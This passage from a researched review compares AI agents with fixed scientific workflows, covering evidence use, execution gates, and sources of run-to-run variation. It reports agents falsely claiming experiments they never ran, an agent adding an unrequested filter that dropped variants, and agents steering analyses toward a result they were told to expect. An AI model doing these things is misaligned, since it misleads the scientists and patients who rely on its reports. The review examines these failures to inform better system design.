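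### What agents do with evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues measured how common such behaviour was in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks had a well-defined path to the answer, such as building a model of a catalyst's surface. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra.

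The best agents came close to the maximum score on some guided workflow tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got full marks for building surfaces and for operating an atomic force microscope when every setting was specified. But on guided molecular simulations, it scored 53% with one harness and 80% with the other. When the microscope tasks left more choices to the agent, its score fell to 40% with one harness and zero with the other, and at the two most open levels it was zero with both. On identifying ions in a solution, the better of its two scores fell from 60% with a few candidate ions to 28% with fifteen or more.

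To examine how the agents had reached their answers, the researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. Human experts also labeled some of the steps, and their labels mostly agreed with the model's. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it. The agent revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26% of them. In one run, an agent asked for possible structures of an unknown molecule and received a list of 20 that included the right one, but it ignored the list and guessed at other structures one by one.

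The 68% figure should be read with care, because agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on workflow tasks, where they did best, and in 60% of runs on the tasks that required hypotheses. So ignoring a tool's output can't always lead to failure, and in a routine analysis most outputs probably give no reason to change the plan. Ignoring outputs is much more dangerous when the data are unusual, as in the *U2AF1* case. Ríos-García and colleagues make the stronger argument that even a correct answer is poorly justified if the agent ignored contrary evidence to reach it, because nobody knows whether the same process will work on a new problem.

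Researchers also gave agents a head start by inserting steps from an earlier successful run into their history. On workflow tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. On harder tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A head start seems to help most when the remaining steps are already fairly clear.

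In a statistical model of the results, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its difficulty for 30.1%, and the harness for only 1.5%. The harness figure doesn't measure the effect of choosing between a fixed workflow and an agent, because both harnesses were simple agent loops. One had the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and the other used structured tool calls. The study didn't test a fixed workflow, or a system with separate reviewers like the one in the particle-physics study.

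The average difference between these two similar harnesses is small, but some individual differences are large. Changing the ordinary code around GPT-OSS-120B raised its score on building surfaces from zero with the text-based harness to 100% with structured tool calls. The model often produced malformed output, which neither harness attempted to repair.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may handle evidence better, but a recent test is discouraging. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the news site The Decoder, describes how nine agents submitted 135 papers on open research questions from US national laboratories. None met all of the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra did best. Several agents claimed to have run experiments that never took place,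 so some newer agents still report evidence they don't have. The result doesn't show that agents have failed to improve, because these questions were much more open than most of the tasks in the older study.

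## Designs that let the model choose but restrict what can run

An agent that writes its own code decides both what to do next and what the computer runs. In mixed designs, the model still makes choices, but people or ordinary code limit what can run. In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) use the term "execution authority" for the component that fixes what runs. They identify it by finding the last machine-readable specification that the computer accepts as instructions, which is the model's own program for an agent that writes Python and the file that people wrote for an ordinary Snakemake workflow.

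### Picking from validated tools

A lab can give an agent a list of tested tools and no way to write code. For the patient with anaemia, the list might contain an aligner, a sorting program, a coverage tool, two variant callers and a filter. The agent still works in a loop, but it can only call these tools, with inputs that pass each tool's schema gate. If the list has no tool for counting reads with a mapping quality of zero, the agent can't count them.

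*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* proposes this design because a deterministic tool returns the same result whenever it runs on the same inputs. *ADEPT* (George, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) presents a teaching framework that wraps existing software, such as Nextflow pipelines, as tools for an agent. Guo and colleagues restrict the choice of tools further by giving the model, at each of RADAgent's 16 steps, only the tools for that step.

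*Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (Sochat and Milroy, 2026) tested something close to this design on variant calling. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, received a goal, data from three samples and a catalogue of Snakemake wrappers, which are packaged single steps such as aligning or sorting. It added one step at a time to a workflow file and ran it, and the harness removed any step that failed. In four runs the agent also wrote steps as shell commands, so it wasn't fully restricted to packaged steps.

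Of 21 runs, 19 produced a usable set of variants, and 18 of those sets exactly matched the output of a human-written workflow. The agent's own workflows varied, though, with between 3 and 11 steps and seven different sequences of operations.

In the one usable run that didn't match, the agent added a quality filter that nobody had asked for. The calls had matched the reference perfectly before the filter removed 230 variant sites, about a third of the reference set. This may not be a scientific mistake, since a careful analyst might also filter, and Sochat and Milroy acknowledge that their reference is only one way to do the task. But a clinic that didn't know about the filter could report fewer variants for one patient than for another with no biological reason.

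The same design can control laboratory instruments. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* describes a system that gives a model 30 tools for operating an electron microscope. In one test, the model was told to tilt the stage to 95°. It requested that angle, the gate rejected the call because the limit is 80°, and the model reported the rejection and suggested an angle within the limit. All of the published tests used a simulator, so it's hard to know how well the system works on a real microscope. The developers also have a patent pending on related technology. With one small model, up to 3 of 15 tests failed because the model sometimes put the calls in the wrong order, which a gate that checks one call at a time can't detect.

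### Drafting a workflow, then freezing it

The model can also do all of its work before anything runs. For example, a model asked to find acquired mutations in bone marrow samples drafts a Snakemake workflow, from alignment to filtering. A program checks the draft, including whether every input already exists or comes from an earlier step. A bioinformatician then reads the draft, corrects a filter setting and saves the workflow under a version number. From then on, Snakemake runs that version on every patient's samples without the model.

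Patients 7 and 8 go through the same steps, even though a second draft might have been different. In return for this consistency, the lab gives up the agent's ability to react to an unusual result.

*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* describes a strict version, in which code builds the graph from a record that the model fills in. *Reifying Research Logic* gives the model more to do. Its system, QLWF, is for quantitative syntax, the study of grammar through numbers such as the distance between linked words in a sentence. QLWF has a library of 48 building blocks, each of which does one operation and has declared input and output data types. The system classifies the question, selects blocks, plans how to connect them and sets their parameters. A last stage checks the structure and data types, and the researcher can edit or reject the workflow before running it.

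The main test had 64 tasks. Each method attempted every task three times with the same model, GLM-5. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that passed each check.

| Method | Correct structure | Ran successfully | Plausible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 71.4 | 68.2 | 32.8 |
| One prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 75.5 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| A plan, then a workflow | 85.9 | 85.9 | 42.7 |
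| QLWF | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |

About half of the single-prompt workflows that ran gave implausible output, so a successful run is poor evidence that a drafted workflow is correct. QLWF did far better, but its checks may not explain all of the difference, because its model also received information about the field at every stage. The standard for "plausible" is also fairly loose. An average distance between linked words passes if it is between 2 and 5, even if it is wrong for that text. The team also wrote its own benchmark.

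A lab can still revise a frozen workflow. On 12 revision tasks, each run three times, QLWF succeeded in all 36 trials and used about a third of the tokens that a complete redraft needed. It changed only the affected part each time, which is useful if a person has already checked the rest.

*CyberNeuro* (Ren, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to brain imaging, except that the model drafts a new graph for each request. The model can use only registered tools, and fixed code checks the inputs, file locations and permissions before running anything. In a test with deliberately faulty jobs, these early checks didn't change which jobs failed, but they cut the median time to reject a job from 112 seconds to less than one second. Only a separate check of the output files stopped jobs that had produced nothing from counting as complete. CyberNeuro also covers less than its list of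 tools suggests. In a trial of 28 pipelines, 12 passed, 14 failed with the chosen data or software, and two lacked external software they needed.

### Operating an existing pipeline

Many labs have a workflow they trust, and most of their effort goes into setting it up for each new experiment. An agent can do this setup by changing the workflow's settings without changing its code. For variant calling, it would read the clinic's notes and a quality report, choose the thresholds, start the workflow and inspect the output. Bandara and colleagues designed BaseCamp for this kind of work, and established tools do all of the sequence analysis.

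Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026) built a detailed example for microscopy, described in *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*. In an optical pooled screen, researchers disrupt many genes across one large population of cells, photograph the cells, and read a short genetic barcode inside each cell that identifies the disrupted gene. A Snakemake pipeline called Brieflow then matches the barcodes to the images. This can involve terabytes of data and take several days, and the right settings vary with the cells, the microscope and the chemistry.

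Brieflow-auto is a harness that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, operate this pipeline. The researcher first describes the experiment and answers questions about anything missing. Each screen has 212 settings, but in the two runs with surviving records, the agent needed to ask only 6 and 9 questions. Most of the other values came from the written description, the lab's defaults, the data or trials of different settings. After the researcher approves the plan, each of the pipeline's seven modules goes through the same cycle:

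1. Configure: the agent tries different settings on sample images, within ranges that the developers set.
2. Validate: a script compares the chosen settings with the pipeline's requirements, which takes seconds and can save hours of computing.
3. Run: a monitor watches the jobs. If one runs out of memory, the monitor gives it more and resumes. It has similar remedies for a few other known problems and stops for anything else.
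4. Check: code compares the module's quality measurements with fixed thresholds, and a failure pauses the run for review.

During a run, the agent may not edit the pipeline's code, change the quality thresholds, guess a fact that only the researcher knows, or retry a failure of an unknown kind. Di Bernardo and colleagues found that written instructions weren't enough. Runs failed mainly because the agent lost track of what had already happened, so scripts now check, for example, whether a module is complete. They don't report any attempt to make the agent break the other rules, so it's unclear how reliably the agent follows them.

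They then reran five screens that people had already analysed by hand. The table counts usable cells, meaning those the pipeline could confidently match to a single gene. The last two columns give usable cells as a percentage of the cells that reached a later stage of the analysis.

| Screen | Usable cells, by hand (millions) | Usable cells, with agent (millions) | Change | Usable share, by hand | Usable share, with agent |
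|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denali | 11.08 | 11.51 | +3.8% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Jebel | 1.43 | 1.49 | +4.4% | 52.8% | 51.3% |
| Kilimanjaro | 2.22 | 2.74 | +23.4% | 48.1% | 59.2% |
| Mayon | 2.19 | 3.04 | +39.2% | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| Shasta | 6.76 | 8.16 | +20.6% | 49.2% | 59.1% |

These gains are large for some screens, but they measure yield, not accuracy. A looser setting could also produce more matches by accepting doubtful ones. Some evidence against this is that a larger share of the barcode reads matched the experiment's barcode library in the two screens where both analyses recorded that share. The comparison also can't separate the agent's contribution from other changes to the pipeline. It doesn't measure how much time the researchers saved, though saving time is one of the main reasons to use such a system.

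The next test was a drug screen from another laboratory, which Brieflow wasn't designed for. It used an unfamiliar microscope format and a different sequencing chemistry, and it compared treated cells with untreated ones. The agent had to report each defect to Brieflow's maintainers, with evidence and a proposed fix that wouldn't break existing uses, whereas an open-ended agent might have patched the code and carried on. The maintainers reviewed the proposals and adapted some that didn't suit the way the code was organised. Once they merge a fix, every later screen can use it.

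Six of the 11 entries in the published list of changes concern problems that raised no error. In one, the pipeline added up the wells in each column of a plate when it should have summarised them separately, and an audit of the quality outputs found the mistake. Reviewing every fix is slower than letting the agent repair the code during the run, but the delay seems reasonable when a bad repair could also raise no error. All but one of the listed changes were in the pipeline by publication, and the other was still in review.

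### A gate for the whole workflow

Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts at ten organisations (counting one independent consultant) to find out what industrial researchers want from such systems. The organisations work in areas such as food, chemicals and semiconductor materials. The experts wanted stable, repeatable computations for anything that enters the scientific record, but also wanted to try alternatives quickly by describing them in plain language. One chemistry team contrasted "playing with a chatbot" with the reproducible work an organisation needs.

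The counts are weaker evidence for this than the remarks. Software searched the transcripts for 20 text patterns per theme and found 527 mentions of themes that the study groups under determinism, compared with 300 for flexibility. But the largest determinism theme, with 191 mentions, is integration with other systems, and its most frequently matched pattern was "API", the usual term for an interface between programs. Someone who wants a tool to connect to the company's database isn't necessarily asking for repeatable results.

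Strickland and colleagues turned the two wishes into five-point scales.

| Score | Execution determinism | Conversational flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generated code runs with no formal check beforehand | No conversational interface |
| 2 | Mostly checks during the run, with weak ones beforehand | Plain language helps with forms or searches but doesn't control what runs |
| 3 | Developers define the tools, and checks are partial | Plain language helps to write or edit a separate workflow |
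| 4 | Tool calls must pass strong checks before they run | Plain language directly selects tools and inputs through structured calls |
| 5 | Code checks an explicit workflow before it runs | Free-form language or an agent loop drives actions with few constraints |

The first scale measures how strictly a system checks an action before running it and whether the system keeps a specification that a lab can replay, not whether repeated runs agree.

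Three language models, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored 20 systems five times each. The table gives the range of average scores within each group.

| Group | Systems | Determinism | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes code or acts freely | General chat, GitHub Copilot, AutoGPT-style agents, ReAct-style agents | 1.0–2.3 | 3.1–5.0 |
| Developers define the tools | LangChain, SciAgents, Semantic Kernel | 2.5–3.3 | 4.1–5.0 |
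| Every tool call must pass a schema | OpenAI tool-calling, Copilot Studio | 4.0–4.4 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Workflow platform with help in plain language | n8n, Snakemaker-style tools, Dataiku | 3.7–4.4 | 3.0 |
| Workflow system | Galaxy, Snakemake, Nextflow, nf-core, workflow registries, AWS Step Functions, Airflow, Kubeflow/Argo | 3.7–5.0 | 1.0–1.8 |

Strickland and colleagues conclude that no system scores high on both flexibility and determinism. That depends on what "high" means, since OpenAI's tool-calling and Microsoft's Copilot Studio score about 4 on both. No system comes near 5 on both, but the definitions almost rule that out, because a 5 for flexibility requires few constraints and a 5 for determinism requires many. Strickland and colleagues accept that the trade-off is partly built into the scales, and that their own proposal couldn't earn a 5 for flexibility.

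Some individual scores are also odd. Nextflow, built mainly to run explicit workflows, averaged 3.7 for determinism, below OpenAI's tool-calling, yet nf-core, a collection of Nextflow workflows, averaged 4.7. The three models agreed well overall, which shows only that they applied the scales similarly. Strickland and colleagues confirmed the median scores themselves and had no independent panel of human experts for comparison.

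They propose a schema gate that checks the whole composed workflow before any step runs. It checks that the graph has no loops, that each output has the type the next step needs, that every parameter has a value, and that every tool is available. Suppose an agent aligns a patient's reads to GRCh38 and then gives the variant caller the GRCh37 reference. A gate that checks one call at a time would allow both calls. The whole-workflow gate would catch the mismatch, but only if the tool descriptions include the reference genome in the data type.

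In this design, the model can discuss and plan freely, but it can run only what passes the gate. It searches a registry of approved workflows, asks the user for missing values and submits a request that names the workflow and its parameters. If the user wants a different setting, the model changes that one value and the gate checks the request again. The main drawback is that the system has to refuse any request that no approved workflow can handle. Strickland and colleagues point out that this may happen most often at the frontier of research, where flexibility matters most. They suggest that a model could draft new tool definitions, which would enter the registry only after passing the usual checks.

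Nobody has tested this architecture, so it's unknown how often the registry would lack a suitable workflow or how much the extra questions would slow researchers down. Eight of the study's ten authors are also affiliated with Intellegens, a company that sells software for industrial research, though the proposed system isn't its existing product. They recruited the interviewees through the company's customer relationships, and firms that already use such software may want different things from firms that don't.

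### What a schema can't catch

As with the slots in a fixed workflow, a request can fit its schema and still be scientifically wrong. Suppose the lab lets an agent set the minimum share of reads that must carry a variant for a filter to keep it, anywhere from 1% to 50%. The agent picks 20%, which is reasonable for inherited variants because they normally appear in about half or all of the reads. But a mutation that affects one of a gene's two copies in a fifth of the patient's marrow cells appears in only about 10% of the reads (0.2 × 0.5), so the filter removes it.

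A model can also choose a valid tool that doesn't fit the request. Ren and colleagues gave CyberNeuro's model eight requests, and it chose the right pipeline for seven. The eighth was for a measure of how strongly each small volume of the brain is connected to the others, but the model chose a pipeline that converts scanner files to a standard format. With suitable input files, that pipeline could run without an error and produce valid files that don't contain the requested measure.

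Sochat and Milroy found a similar gap when their agent translated job scripts into the format of Flux, a program that schedules work on computing clusters. All 982 translations passed Flux's check, but the check only confirms that Flux accepts the script. The agent had flagged 1,033 cases in which the original instruction had no equivalent in Flux, including requests for a set amount of memory. A translated script could therefore be valid and still lack something its author had asked for.

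When none of the available tools fits, the model should ask or refuse. The tests of CyberNeuro's small model included only four such cases. The model called a tool in all four before specialised training and in none afterwards.

A lab can narrow the gap by adding more scientific rules to the schema, such as allowing the 20% threshold only for samples marked "inherited". BaseCamp also looks across the stages of a run for samples that pass each check separately but are implausible as a whole. Bandara and colleagues report that this finds problems that ordinary monitoring misses. But even a gate over the whole workflow would have passed the *U2AF1* analyses, because GRCh38 was an accepted reference and the steps were compatible.

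## Whether the same question gives the same result twice

Suppose a lab gives an agent the same patient's sequencing reads and the same request on Monday and Thursday. The agent may take different steps each time and still produce the same list of variants. The lists may also differ, even if every tool it used is deterministic. A fixed workflow's results can vary too, but mainly where a model fills a slot, a tool uses random numbers, or an outside database changes.

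### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is sampling. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

The setting τ is the temperature. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model would pick the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that even sampled text repeats exactly if the lab fixes the random-number generator, the model, its input and the numerical details of the computation.

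Those numerical details are hard to keep constant because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 in BF16, a compact number format that many models use. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing in between. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the total stays at 1 because each is less than half the gap.

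An error this small can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run by Yuan and colleagues at temperature zero, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. The team tested four small models, now old, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests the computer processes together). One model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with zero when it used FP32, a more precise number format.

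Batch size can affect a model's output because it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that calls this the main reason model services give varying answers at temperature zero, since the batch size changes with the load on the server. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt gave the same output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different one from the 58th token onwards in a batch of eight. Special software can remove the effect, with an average slowdown of about 34% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). That helps a lab that runs its own model, but customers of a commercial service usually can't control how it processes their requests.

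A provider can also update a model without changing the name that the lab's code uses. Neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero protects against this. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, describe their measurements as a snapshot, partly because models change with updates. Some providers offer versions with a date in the name, which a lab can keep using until the provider withdraws them.

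An agent without a fixed method has to work one out on every run, so small differences are more likely to grow. In a fixed workflow, only the value in the slot affects what runs next, but an agent's loop adds all of the model's wording to the history, where a single different token can lead to a different tool call.

| Source | Example | What a lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model picks the second most likely token | Set the temperature to zero, or fix the seed |
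| Numerical effects | A busier server adds numbers in another order | Run its own model with deterministic software |
| Model updates | The same name now points to a newer model | Use a dated version, or keep a copy of the weights |
| Changing inputs | A database adds new entries between runs | Save a copy of the data and the tool outputs |
| A method rebuilt on each run | The agent chooses a different filter | Fix the method in a tool, or save the code |

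### Fixing the method in a tool

In May 2026, *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* directly compared a fixed method with a rebuilt one. Its system, FORTHought, serves eleven researchers at a research centre in Greece. One of its tools analyses photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser or lamp excites it. A doctoral student had been measuring this light at 21 excitation powers and analysing the spectra by hand, which took about two weeks per set of measurements.

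The developers first built a tool from their own understanding of the work. They then asked the student thirty questions over two sessions, and seven of the answers contradicted what they had built. For example, they had fitted the peaks with a Lorentzian curve, but the student used a Voigt curve, which suits noisy spectra better. They had also fixed the wavelength range, but the student moved it as the peak shifted. The student had refined this routine over four years without writing it down. The final tool takes minutes, and its main result is within 0.02 of the student's.

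The paper describes the difference between the two approaches with a pair of formulas. When a model writes its own analysis code, the result of run *i* is

*R*ᵢ = *f*(*D*, *P*, τ, *s*ᵢ)

where *D* is the data, *P* the prompt, τ the temperature and *s*ᵢ the random seed. The method is somewhere inside *f*, and it can change whenever the seed does. With a fixed tool *T*, the model chooses only the tool's inputs, *x*, and the tool does the rest:

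*R* = *T*(*D*, *x*)

Two runs with the same data and the same *x* give the same result, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the same *x* twice.

The researchers gave FORTHought and three commercial systems the same file and plain-language prompt, and ran each system four times. The main result was the exponent *b* in the formula *I* = *aP*ᵇ, where *I* is the brightness of the peak and *P* is now the excitation power. An exponent of 1 means doubling the power doubles the brightness.

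| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent *b* | 1.025 | 0.899–1.000 | 1.001–1.025 | about 0.24 |
| Standard deviation of *b* | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.010 | not applicable |
| Largest spread in peak brightness | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | not applicable |
| Average time per run (min:sec) | 0:34 | 4:21 | 5:15 | 1:50 |

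GPT-5.5 found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and it subtracted the background in several ways across the runs. Claude always found one peak but used a different wavelength range each time, and in most runs it fitted the wrong feature of the spectrum. Gemini missed a necessary unit conversion in all four runs and fitted the wrong region, so none of its results were valid.

Even the tool's output wasn't identical. Two of its four output files matched byte for byte, but a third differed in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient because of rounding. The difference is too small to matter scientifically, but it shows that numerical effects can change the output of ordinary software too.

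Some of the variation in the exponent is too small to matter. The researchers fitted the data separately with a different curve and range and got 1.036, with a fit uncertainty of ±0.027. By that standard, Claude's exponents are compatible with the tool's, but GPT-5.5's lowest value isn't. Claude usually fitted the wrong feature, though, so a stable and plausible number is weak evidence that the method was right. Gemini's exponents also clustered, but around a meaningless value. The first version of the tool, which had seven mistakes, could have been just as repeatable as the last.

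The test is seriously limited because it used one dataset and only four runs. If a system departed from its usual answer in 20% of runs, all four runs would still give the usual answer about 41% of the time (0.8^4). The small number of runs matters more for the model's choice of *x* than for the tool's own calculation, which is fixed by design.

The bigger problem is that only the tool contained the student's method. The commercial systems had to guess which curve, range and background the student would have used, and nobody could have guessed all thirty answers. So the test mostly compares a specified method with an unspecified one. The paper acknowledges that the test doesn't rule out repeatable results from models that write their own code. A fairer test would put the interview answers in every system's prompt.

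Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents one human team's documented method for analysing a well-known dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The agents could depart from the method where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's original figure. At least for this analysis, a written method can therefore remove much of the variation even when the agent still writes the code.

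### How steadily a model chooses a tool's inputs

In *ChatSpatial*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often a model chooses the same tool and inputs. ChatSpatial is a system for spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a slice of tissue. It offers more than 60 analysis methods through 20 tools, each with a schema. The researchers gave eight requests to three small models, ten times each, at a temperature of 1.

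The models picked the same tool for a given request in all 240 trials, but the researchers had written each request to fit only one tool. They expect vaguer requests to give less consistent choices.

The inputs were much less consistent. The models agreed 75.7% of the time when the schema listed the allowed values and 58.3% of the time for free text. With listed values, Claude Haiku 4.5 was completely consistent, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 68.8% and GPT-5 Mini reached 58.3%.

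In ChatSpatial, some of these inputs determine which method runs. One tool estimates the mix of cell types at each spot in the tissue, and its "method" input selects one of several competing programs. A model could call this tool every time and still run different analyses. The 100% figure therefore depends partly on how the developers divided the methods into tools. FORTHought avoids most of this problem by putting the student's choices inside the tool, which leaves the model with less to decide.

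Restricting the model still helped. When the researchers asked for Python code instead, 15% of Claude's programs and 42% of Gemini's contained syntax errors, even on tasks well suited to Python. GPT-5 Mini produced no code for five of the eight requests. The models had no documentation or examples, so an agent that had them would probably do better.

### Different steps, same answer

An agent can also vary its steps without changing the result. In Sochat and Milroy's variant-calling test, 20 of the 21 runs produced a workflow. These workflows used seven different sequences of operations, but 18 of the 19 usable results (95%) exactly matched the reference.

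The seven sequences had much in common. All 20 workflows aligned the reads, and 18 or 19 of them had separate steps for sorting, indexing and calling. Some of the differences came from combining two operations into one step. Much of the method was also fixed before the agent started, because the agent chose from a catalogue of packaged tools and the researchers had installed the same versions of the main programs for the reference workflow.

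"Exactly" here means that the files had the same positions and DNA changes after the researchers converted them to a common form. The researchers didn't check whether each sample had the variant on one or both copies of the chromosome, which can matter a great deal to a patient. With only 19 runs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%. If the two runs without a usable result count as failures, the observed rate is 18 out of 21, or 86%.

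Cui and Alexander found more variation on a task that left more open. They asked six models to analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fit a straight line relating that rate to the number of appointments, and draw a chart. They used two styles of prompt and four temperatures, with ten attempts for each combination, which makes 480 attempts. (One model, GPT-5-mini, ran only at its default temperature.)

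The results varied even at temperature zero. The slope of the line was positive in some runs and negative in others. Most of the variation came from how the models prepared the data. For example, they handled ties in the sorting order differently, which changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. They also differed in whether they kept records with no organisation, which changed the data used to fit the line.

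Although the sign of the slope changed between runs, most slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the human analysis, so most runs supported the same conclusion. A few runs gave a slope that a reader could have taken for a real effect. The models wrote their code without seeing whether it worked, so the study provides little evidence about agents that can inspect and correct their results. Such agents might fix crashes but miss a different way of breaking ties, which doesn't cause a crash.

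How repeatable a system looks therefore depends on what the lab compares, because a yes-or-no conclusion can stay the same when a precise measurement changes. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse published studies five times each. The majority conclusion matched the original in 80% of the studies, but the average effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 24%.

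### Saving the code

A lab can save the code an agent writes and rerun it later without using the model. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study saved their analysis code, and 20 of Sochat and Milroy's 21 runs produced a Snakemake workflow. If the lab also keeps the data, the software versions and any random seeds, rerunning the code should give the same result apart from small numerical differences, however unpredictable the agent was when it wrote the code.

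If the analysis itself calls a model, the lab can save the model's answers too. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, do this in a system that uses a model to compare large numbers of analyses. It stores each answer under a fingerprint of the prompt, the model, the data and the schema. If none of these has changed, a rerun uses the stored answer and gives byte-identical output. (Replaying an agent's whole run from its logs takes more, because the tools and databases it consulted may have changed.)

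A written description of the method is less reliable than code, but it's easier for a scientist to check. In *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for such descriptions. One model writes the description and the code, and a second model writes new code from the description alone. If the two programs give the same result, the description was complete enough to reproduce the analysis. Across 1,032 tasks, higher pass rates were associated with higher accuracy, though the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

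If an agent saves its code, anyone can repeat the finished analysis. Inconsistency remains a problem only if the lab asks the agent to start again for the next patient. The lab can avoid this by running the saved code on the new sample, which turns the agent's draft into a fixed workflow.

### When several methods are defensible

Variation isn't always a defect. Scientists disagree about how to analyse data, and a single fixed method can hide that disagreement. In the original football study, of the 29 teams that analysed the same data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Balaji and colleagues report that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference between players. A fixed workflow could have given any one of these results on every run without showing the others.

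Other studies with human analysts found similar disagreements. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In a finance study, the spread of results across 164 teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. An ordinary error bar doesn't include this spread, because it is calculated for one fixed method.

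Gao and Xiao tried the same thing with 150 AI agents, using ten years of trading data for one US investment fund. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6% a year. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents, and agents that made the same choice got nearly the same answer. Both measures are reasonable, so the disagreement shows that the question was ambiguous, which a workflow that always counted shares would not have revealed.

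Ambiguous questions can't explain all of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues told their agents exactly which quantity to estimate and had another model audit the work. In a study of television news and political views, the runs that passed the audit still produced both positive and negative estimates.

This is a strong argument against relying on one fixed method, but the spread of an agent's answers doesn't necessarily measure the real uncertainty, because some of the spread is error. A third of Bertran and colleagues' 4,946 runs failed the audit, and Gemini's missed unit conversion in the FORTHought test wasn't a defensible choice either.

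Agents also overlook methods that people use. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in the finance study had used an approach based on relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The spread of answers also depends on the model. When Gao and Xiao gave the same ambiguous question to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 of them chose to count shares, and the spread in the answers about volume shrank from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points.

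The spread can also reflect what the agent expects to find. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that immigration increases support for the welfare state and others that it reduces it. Each agent tried 100 analyses of the same survey data and chose one to report. The two groups tended to reach opposite results, even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Across this and three similar questions, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review of their methods.

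Making the agents agree doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread a lot within some groups, but mostly because the agents copied. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

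Miao and colleagues propose using the variation to judge individual results. Their "m-value" is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low value suggests that the result depends on an unusual choice of method. They estimate the m-value by having agents try many analyses and record them all, including those that nobody would normally report.

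Gao and Xiao's solution looks more like a fixed workflow. One agent lists the reasonable choices for a study, another rejects the invalid ones, and a third writes a script that runs a grid of analyses combining the remaining choices. The script is deterministic, so anyone can repeat all the analyses. They applied the method to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 each. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The method can still miss choices the first agent didn't list.

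A clinic could do something similar with its variant filter. It would use one threshold for every patient, so that their results are comparable, and run a second script to try the other reasonable thresholds. If a variant appears at some thresholds but not others, the clinic could note this in the report.

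## How the two compare on cases the designers did not foresee

People who design a fixed workflow have to guess what its inputs will look like. An agent can adapt to inputs that its designers did not expect, but it can also adapt badly. The best way to find out whether it adapts well more often than badly is to test both designs on the same cases, and only a few studies have done this.

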